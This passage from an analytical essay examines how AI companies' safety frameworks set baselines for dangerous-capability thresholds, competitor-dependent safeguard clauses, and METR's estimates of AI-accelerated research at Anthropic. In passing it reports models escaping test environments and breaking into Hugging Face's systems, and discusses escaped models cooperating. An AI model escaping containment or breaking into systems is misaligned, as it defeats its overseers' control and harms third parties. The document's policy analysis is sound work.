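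OpenAI first applied this level to GPT-6 Astra, announcing in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control.

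OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the conclusion did not depend on that comparison. Astra would still have met the conditions if Sol had been equally good, or if a rival had already published something similar. A baseline like Microsoft's would have required OpenAI to ask what attackers could already do with other models, and if they could already do enough, Astra could have been cleared. Instead, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It released Astra two days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI again decided for itself whether the safeguards were good enough.

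Ability thresholds still involve a comparison. When OpenAI wrote the Critical level, it had to pick an ability that earlier tools did not provide, or the threshold would have covered ordinary hacking software. OpenAI made that comparison once, in advance, and nobody has to repeat it for each model. The conditions also shift a little with time, because a "hardened" target becomes harder to break into as defenders improve their systems. A model that met the conditions in 2026 might fail them in 2030.

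Words such as "many" are also open to interpretation. OpenAI's published examples of expert-led work involve a browser and an operating system, and a company looking for an excuse could have argued that these were too few to count as "many". OpenAI took the more demanding reading, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

The word "existing" gives OpenAI's lower cybersecurity level, High, a rolling baseline that the company may never have intended. A model reaches High by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the attacks from start to finish. OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026. Another developer using the same wording could argue that those models had already removed the bottlenecks, and that its own model had none left to remove.

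### Whether a fixed date can last

The Frontier Model Forum calls fixed baselines "static" and rolling ones "marginal". Besides "risk creep", it warns that a marginal approach lets an irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everyone else. In the invented example, the new model more than triples novices' chance of success compared with the best alternative available in 2023. But once a careless company publishes the free model with its 9% success rate, the obligations of every other company with a rolling baseline immediately shrink.

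A framework can mix the two approaches because it usually contains two decisions. The company first decides whether a model is dangerous without safeguards, and then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI for the first decision, but may take rivals' models into account in the second. A reader who checks only the capability threshold may therefore think the framework is stricter than it is.

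The Forum regards the choice of baseline as an open question and thinks a common industry approach would help. The latest frameworks still show the inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found in 2025 and Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a baseline at a specific date for one kind of weapon but state no baseline for another serious threat.

Critics of fixed dates usually object that they age badly and that nobody can recreate the conditions of 2023. The second objection is largely right. Downloadable models from that year still exist, but companies have withdrawn many of the closed ones, search engines have changed, and trial participants have had years of practice with chatbots. A developer that promises a comparison with 2023 therefore has to estimate much of the baseline. A fixed date keeps the baseline from drifting, but an interested party can still choose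 a high estimate for it. In the example, if a company put the 2023 success rate at 6% instead of 3%, its new model would no longer double that rate.

Still, the estimate often doesn't have to be precise. If the new model is at 10%, a doubling rule gives the same answer for any 2023 baseline below 5%. Google DeepMind's baseline is easier to test because an internet-only comparison group can approximate it without recreating the past.

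Ageing causes a different problem, because once every new model far exceeds the 2021 baseline, the threshold no longer separates a model that gives novices a 10% chance of success from one that gives them 60%. Companies need higher thresholds to tell such models apart, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons. The old threshold is still useful, though, because it keeps the safeguards in place after the ability has become common. Evidence that the world outside AI had changed would be a better reason to revise a dated baseline. For instance, if improved screening of DNA orders cut novices' unaided success rate from 2% to 0.5%, a comparison with 2021 would understate what a model adds today.

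The effect of these uncertainties depends on what a company does when it can't resolve them. OpenAI reports in its legal framework that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. A company that applied the same practice to the baseline would adopt the stronger safeguards if it were unsure whether the 2023 rate was 3% or 6%.

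## Clauses that tie safeguards to competitors' models

A company can set its capability threshold without considering rivals' models and still consider them when it decides what safeguards a dangerous model needs. Several frameworks contain a clause that allows this. If a rival releases a model of similar ability with weaker safeguards, the company may use that model as its baseline, which makes its own stricter safeguards appear to achieve very little.

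Suppose that unrestricted use of either company's model raises novices' chance of success at a harmful task from 2% to 10%, and that the first company's safeguards always work. While its model is the only one available, the safeguards lower the success rate by eight percentage points, from 10% to 2%. Once the rival releases its model without safeguards, novices can use that one and succeed 10% of the time whatever the first company does. On this calculation, the first company's safeguards no longer reduce the risk. They still cost money, delay releases and sometimes block legitimate research, so the company has an obvious reason to weaken them.

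### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI put its clause in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, under the heading "Marginal risk". The clause covers a rival that develops or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area, such as biology, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
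2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it came out. The fourth condition provides some protection, though. If two companies had this clause and judged each other accurately, they could not drive each other's safeguards down, because each would have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other's.

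The protection depends on that accuracy. Suppose both companies block 80% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other's rate by ten points and sets its own rate one point above its estimate. The first company thinks its rival blocks 70% and drops to 71%. The rival then thinks the first blocks 61% and drops to 62%. After one more round they are at 53% and 44%, and neither has knowingly broken the condition. The other three conditions would probably slow this decline, since each company would have to announce every reduction.

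In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues report that the company removed this line in September 2025, but the new version still said that Google might adjust the level of security protecting a model's weights from theft if that model was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

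Comparison with rivals makes most sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download. The European Union's code of practice appears to allow comparison with open models when assessing this risk. But "publicly available" could also describe a closed model that people can use only through an interface. That model's weights are still secret, so a thief would still have reason to steal Google's weights. Google also attached no list of conditions like OpenAI's.

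OpenAI's clause may change, because the company is rewriting the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new practices as work in progress.

### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic began with a narrow exception and has since rebuilt its whole policy around the behaviour of competitors.

| Policy | When Anthropic could use weaker safeguards | Reason | What it promised in return |
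|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | AI might help to stop the bad actor | To consult governments |
| October 2024 | When another developer was at or near one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world | Anthropic would add only a little risk | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
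| Version 3, February 2026 | Anthropic plans less demanding safeguards from the start, and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry | A company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe | To publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals |

The 2023 emergency exception would have let Anthropic take risks to prevent a worse one. The 2024 clause would have let it lower its safeguards if this added little to a danger that somebody else had created, even if it prevented nothing.

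Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) then separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its existing ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop theft by states appears only among the recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. However, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level.

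Williams and Freund describe the central change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When too little is known about rivals, version 3 therefore leaves Anthropic's safeguards at the weaker level, whereas the 2024 clause kept them high because the company had to make a case for lowering them.

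Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary. Under the third commitment, if a competitor has a much better safeguard that costs about the same, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but will not necessarily delay.

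These commitments don't cover what is probably the most dangerous situation, a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic would have no lead, and not all of its rivals would be careful, so neither promise to delay would apply. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the commitments don't cover. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

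If every developer copied the 2024 clause, all of them would start with strong safeguards and keep them until one defected. Under version 3, they could all start with weaker safeguards and wait for the others to strengthen theirs. Although both sets of rules are conditional, equally well-meaning companies could end up with very different safeguards depending on which set they adopted.

### Rules for arguing from marginal risk

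Version 3.4 also restricts how Anthropic may cite rivals to justify going ahead. The policy uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean the argument that Anthropic's own risks are relatively lower, given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Calling those risks unavoidable treats the rivals' conduct as fixed, which allows two developers to each use the other as an excuse to proceed.

Extra rules apply if Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed. It must then disclose four things in its risk report:

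- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a risk report. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the board, must also approve it. A minor argument about competitors can therefore trigger the disclosures without requiring the extra approval. Anthropic decides how large a role the argument plays. It also decides whether the industry-wide risk is high, and the policy gives no figure for what counts as high.

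Regardless of any of this, Anthropic also promises in the policy to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds relatively little to the total. This is probably the most valuable of the rules, because reporting a small marginal risk is much less misleading when the absolute risk appears next to it.

### Absolute and marginal risk in the Risk Reports

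Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, assessed four threats. Its ratings ranged from "very low" for automated research to low, with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said that the rating for novel weapons held for both marginal and absolute risk, because its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not help much with such weapons. If a model can do little harm, it hardly matters whether the assessor subtracts the risk that rivals' models pose, so a case like this does not really test the rules for marginal arguments.

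The report defines absolute risk in an unusual way, as the risk that the industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Suppose there are five developers. Anthropic's models carry a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, and each of the other four, being less careful, carries a 1% risk. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 4%, but the absolute risk under Anthropic's definition is only about 0.5%, because it is calculated as if all five developers carried a 0.1% risk.

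Anthropic's figure is still useful because it shows whether the company's practices would be good enough if everyone followed them. It also prevents the company from using worse competitors as an excuse. But it leaves out the careless rivals whose conduct is supposed to justify the marginal argument, so Anthropic could report two low ratings while the actual danger was high.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* again dealt with both kinds of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this and the amount of new information in *Anthropic Risk Report*, but disputed several of the arguments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

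Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Competitors had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company that compared itself only with its competitors could have concluded that its risk had not changed.

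It is unclear whether any company has formally invoked a competitor clause. Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in September, OpenAI required stronger safeguards. A company can also get much the same result by revising its framework instead of invoking a clause. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model looks dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold.

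### What a company must establish about its rival

In their October 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and colleagues divide the argument for lower safeguards into three steps. The company must show that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

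Companies find the first step hard even with their own models. With a rival's model, they may have to rely on model cards and press releases, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Companies sometimes test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, which could help.

The second step is harder still, because a company may keep its safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons. Some safeguards are also invisible to outside testers, who may see a model answer a dangerous question without knowing that the company monitors such conversations or closes the accounts of people who ask. Two companies can also provide equal protection by different methods, so the lack of a particular filter is weak evidence that a company's protection is worse.

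For the third step, the company has to decide what counts as a "meaningful" increase, then work out which safeguards it can reduce, and by how much, without causing one. None of the frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined explains how to do this.

A company that overestimates its rival's model, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, may lower its own safeguards when it should not, while one that makes the opposite mistakes keeps the safeguards it has. Even a company with no bias will therefore tend to weaken its safeguards too often, and the brief suggests that competitive pressure and a flattering view of one's own safeguards could make the tendency worse. Uncertainty also compounds across the three steps. If a company is 80% sure of each and the errors are independent, it is only 51% sure that all three hold.

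### When misuse risk would stay the same

For misuse, the third step depends on three further conditions. Williams and colleagues call the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Attackers can use a rival's model only if they know about it, and some may have heard only of more famous ones. Under OpenAI's clause, announcing that a rival has a dangerous model with poor safeguards would also tell attackers where to find it. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving the details to a government and publishing only that it had made the change, but outsiders would then have less evidence for checking its reasoning.

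Attackers must also be able to switch easily. Moving from a closed model to an open one can mean renting hardware and getting unfamiliar software to work. In the earlier calculation, the added risk grows quickly if some attackers would not make that effort.

Finally, attackers must gain nothing by using the two models together. Suppose an attack has two stages. The rival's model gives attackers a 60% chance of success at the first stage and 20% at the second, while the careful company's model gives them 20% and 60%. The attack succeeds 12% of the time with either model alone, but 36% of the time with the better model for each stage. Tested separately, the models would look equally dangerous, and the company might conclude that its safeguards no longer mattered. Removing them would triple the attackers' chance of success.

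### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for lower safeguards assumes an attacker who can use either model, but people don't seek out accidental harm. When a chatbot encourages a suicidal user or gives bad medical advice, the user has usually come to it for some other reason, and a worse chatbot that they aren't using does them no harm.

Accidental harm tends to grow with the number of people exposed. Suppose a careless rival has 10 million users and causes one serious incident a year per million users, or 10 in total. A careful company has 500 million users and one-tenth the rate, so it causes 50. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, it will cause 500 incidents a year. Its decision will have caused the additional 450, even though its product is no worse than one already on the market.

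Loss of control does not fit either, since a second model that might escape adds to the risk from the first. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might be worse than the sum of their separate risks, because they could amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies. The brief also mentions structural risks, which arise as AI changes the institutions and incentives around it. These too might grow as more companies deploy risky models.

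A clause limited to misuse would avoid most of these problems. OpenAI limits any change to the area where the rival's model is dangerous, which helps, but one safeguard often serves several purposes. For example, a company that cuts back its monitoring because a rival's model already helps hackers could also lose its best chance of noticing its own model misbehaving.

### Staying in the race and lowering the standard

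The best defence of making safeguards depend on competitors is that a careful company can do harm by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. It calls this a collective action problem because the total risk depends on what all developers do.

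Williams and Freund report a second defence, that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have required very costly safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about version 3 but came to prefer it to the alternatives. A company that kept its promise to pause might fall behind, and one that kept both the promise and the escape clause would have an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not.

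Critics answer that the least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues warn that one defector could cause a rapid fall in safeguards as others tried not to lose ground. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. One company's framework can also affect safeguards at another. For example, Meta's older framework allowed it to weigh benefits when deciding how to release a model below its critical level. If Meta had released a model with light safeguards because of its benefits, companies with competitor clauses could have cited that model to justify weakening their own safeguards, even if their models offered no such benefits.

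The defence and the criticism are partly about different safeguards. A company that delays a model for a year to build security against state attackers may well lose its place at the frontier, whereas filtering dangerous biology requests costs money and annoys some scientists but barely slows development. The collective action argument is therefore much stronger for safeguards that cause long delays than for filters. Anthropic's current policy roughly follows this distinction by keeping its filters unconditionally, while OpenAI's clause could apply to either kind of safeguard.

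The defence also tends to treat rivals' progress as independent of the company's own actions. Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that its work may speed up other developers, who might train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's, work out its methods, or attract investment because it has shown that such models make money. A rival's dangerous model may therefore exist partly because the careful company kept developing its own. If the company then uses the rival's model as its baseline, it subtracts a risk that it helped to create.

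Much also depends on how much good the company does by staying at the frontier, which so far the company judges itself. In February, Anthropic concluded that its continued development passed a cost-benefit test for society because it kept the company able to do beneficial things. This may be true, but few organisations would conclude that their own work failed such a test.

Weakening safeguards could also expose a company to legal liability. Adopting a safeguard shows that the company knew about the risk, so if it later drops the safeguard to match a rival, it will struggle to argue in court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility without a full legal analysis.

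Both companies say the real solution lies outside any one framework. Anthropic wants independent bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, and OpenAI calls for collective action by the companies together with government intervention. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they think Anthropic is doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning requires. They also point to promises Anthropic could make without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

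## The baseline for AI-accelerated research

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay a model apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. To decide what counts as dramatic, the company needs a baseline for how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. Nobody can observe that speed, because researchers at the leading companies already use AI for much of their work. Assessors usually substitute the speed of an earlier period, and the result depends heavily on which period they choose.

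### From an average rate to the fastest rate

In February 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at compressing "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress" into one. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, progress must reach double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate sustained without significant help from AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic can either observe the faster progress or merely expect it, but that AI's automation of research must plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or another input.

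Doubling the rate is more demanding than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's numerical example, a 9-fold scale-up in a year becomes an 81-fold one, since two years at the old rate would give 9 × 9 = 81. The usual quantity to measure is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In general,

speed-up = log(new yearly scale-up) ÷ log(baseline yearly scale-up)

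An 18-fold scale-up is twice as large as a 9-fold one, but by this formula it is only about 1.3 times as fast.

The July wording is mostly harder to satisfy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grew 6-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and 9-fold a year in the fastest stretch. A company that achieved a 50-fold scale-up would have crossed the February threshold of 36-fold but not the July threshold of 81-fold. The July wording also requires progress to reach double the expected rate, which can only make the threshold harder to cross. However, a company can cross it on a forecast alone, and needs only a plausible case that AI is responsible.

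The February wording at least had fixed dates, while the July wording requires someone to decide when AI's help became significant. A developer that chooses a later date can count more of its recent progress as unaided, which probably raises the baseline and makes the threshold harder to cross.

### Asking staff and timing developers

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that its models were not close to automating research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

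One miscounted answer matters more in a sample of 16 than in a large one. Even if the other 15 people had all answered no, and Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as 18% of comparable staff might still have said yes. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not make the staff better at judging what AI had done for them.

METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. A model that cannot replace researchers may still make them much faster. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

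METR had reason to distrust such surveys. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. People who misjudge whether AI sped up their own work are unlikely to estimate accurately how much it has sped up a whole company.

The trial avoided the problem by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, but METR had trouble repeating it with newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which some developers declined to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work. The data still suggested that the newer models helped, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures show.

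Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save half the time on 50 of them and a tenth of the time on the rest. The average saving is 30%. If the developer withholds 40 of the 50 tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 60 tasks is about 17%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the trial.

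Timing individual tasks has also become misleading, since many developers now run several AI agents at once. A developer who takes two hours per task alone might take three hours per task with agents, but finish four tasks in that time. A trial that timed each task would show the developer working 50% slower with AI, even though they finished more than two and a half times as many tasks per hour.

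Researchers in the biology trials worried that the comparison group would secretly use AI, while developers in METR's trial openly avoided working without it. METR is changing the trial's design and exploring alternatives, such as estimating time savings from the transcripts of coding agents. But somebody still has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and fewer people now work without it.

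### From the August report to METR's estimate

According to Anthropic's own figures, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) reasoned that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

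Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's can both be right, because researchers are only one input to research. The report described the situation on July 15, a month before it came out.

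In a review published on November 5, METR judged that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data when it made this judgment.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI, a research group, uses to track AI capabilities. The index combines many tests into one score per model, even when the models have taken different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers around 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. The ratio of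 the slopes is the speed-up, and the earlier line is the baseline.

METR compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

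These ratios look closer together than they are. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and the baseline is the 9-fold yearly scale-up in Anthropic's example, they correspond to the following:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Equivalent yearly scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternatives | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
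| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 81-fold |
| Highest of METR's alternatives | 2.9 | 585-fold |

The confidence interval includes 2, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which fairly summarizes the central estimate. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

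### Which choices move the estimate

The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 comes from changing which companies' models are compared. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration would be a correction.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and on this view METR may largely have measured the benefit of reasoning training, which reached Anthropic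 about a year after it reached OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this account. In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's distance from its threshold depends heavily on whether the wording refers to Anthropic's own past pace or the industry's. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so OpenAI's faster pace would count as a rate sustained without significant help from AI. Anthropic is now progressing only somewhat faster than that, so it would have doubled its own earlier speed without coming close to doubling the industry's fastest unaided speed. An assessor who wanted to show that the threshold was still far off would use the industry's past as the baseline, and one who wanted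 to show that Anthropic had reached it would use Anthropic's.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. He thinks these internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos models and otherwise progressed at the old rate. He says one could argue for that view by looking only at public models.

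A one-off jump can inflate the measured speed-up. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and rises by 29 in the year after some date, so that progress appears to have sped up by a factor of 1.9. If 5 of the 29 points came from a one-off jump, such as a switch to a much larger model, the underlying rate is 24 points a year and the speed-up is 1.6. Progress the next year would then be slower than the first figure implies.

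The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried this on METR's graph with the help of an AI model. Allowing a jump at Mythos reduced the slope ratio to 1.63, and assuming that Mythos took ten weeks to affect research gave 1.69. These are informal fits to a few points, but they show that METR's figure depends partly on treating Mythos as part of a steady trend. Dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast, but does not conclude that METR is wrong.

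The estimate could be too low or too high. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of tests, which makes further improvement harder to detect. If progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR acknowledges it might have been, a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

### Separating AI from computing power and hiring

A slope ratio shows that progress has sped up, but not why. To find the cause, METR examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It needed to know whether any input other than AI had begun to grow faster around the time progress sped up. An input that grows at a constant rate contributes to both slopes, so it cannot by itself explain the change between them.

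METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, but less certain about everything else. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, so outsiders can't check how METR allowed for hiring. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted.

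The 80% makes a surprising difference to the baseline. Set the earlier speed at 1, so that the current speed is 1.9 and the acceleration is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it adds 0.72, and the remaining 0.18 comes from other causes. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times its earlier speed, and AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be today:

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

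Anthropic used this kind of comparison in August, when it said that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. By METR's central figures, that would still have been true in October, even though progress was almost twice as fast as in the past. Version 3.4 also requires progress to reach double the "expected" rate. If that means the rate Anthropic would achieve today without AI, progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast as in the past. The arithmetic simplifies by adding the contributions as if they were separate, although newly hired researchers also use AI.

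Cotra works in the opposite direction, from the speed of progress to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Effective compute depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double. With c as the share of the old rate that came from training compute,

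speed-up needed in algorithms = (2 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

This gives 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the old progress and 3 if it supplied half, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour when computing power is unchanged. Doubling algorithmic progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve, but METR's first trial is a good reason not to treat that as confirmation.

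| What has become faster | Compared with | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Researchers' output, inferred from code by Kwa | Work without coding agents | More than 2 |
| Researchers' labour, inferred from progress by Cotra | Work without AI | About 10 |
| Algorithmic progress, according to Cotra | The pace before AI sped it up | 2–3 |
| Overall progress on the index, according to METR | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |

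A company could truthfully use any of these rows to describe how much AI has accelerated its research. Anthropic's threshold refers to overall progress, which gives the smallest ratio in the table. This choice is defensible because how fast models improve determines how long others have to prepare for them. But a threshold based on labour would probably have alerted the company earlier, because researchers have to become several times more productive before overall progress doubles.

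### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, concluded from the published results that Anthropic already had. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. The next day it filed an amended prospectus saying the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go. The company said it based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

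Relying on a forecast has a safety advantage, because a company that waits until it has measured a doubling will have spent months at the faster pace before it acts, and by then its tests may be too easy to measure the change. It also meant that Anthropic didn't have to decide whether a 1.9-fold increase was close enough to a doubling.

Forecasts of research speed have been poor. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, and that Anthropic's own estimate six weeks before METR's report was at least 1.5. Both were below METR's central figure, which suggests that waiting for certainty would be the more dangerous mistake. A company could still use the same flexibility to forecast a slowdown and postpone its obligations.

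If progress keeps accelerating, the choice of baseline will matter less. The estimate based on all developers' models is about three-quarters of METR's main estimate. If that proportion held, it would reach 2 when the main estimate reached about 2.7. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, the acceleration should stop, because a company that has finished catching up should settle at its new speed. Another year of scores would help distinguish continued acceleration from catching up, but by then it will be even harder to find people who remember how quickly the work went without AI.

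## What happens when interested parties choose the comparison in other fields

An AI developer gains from a baseline that makes its model look safe, but nobody has directly measured whether this affects which baseline it chooses. Researchers have come closer in medicine and forest conservation, where interested parties have made many comparisons and outsiders can check some of them.

### Drug trials

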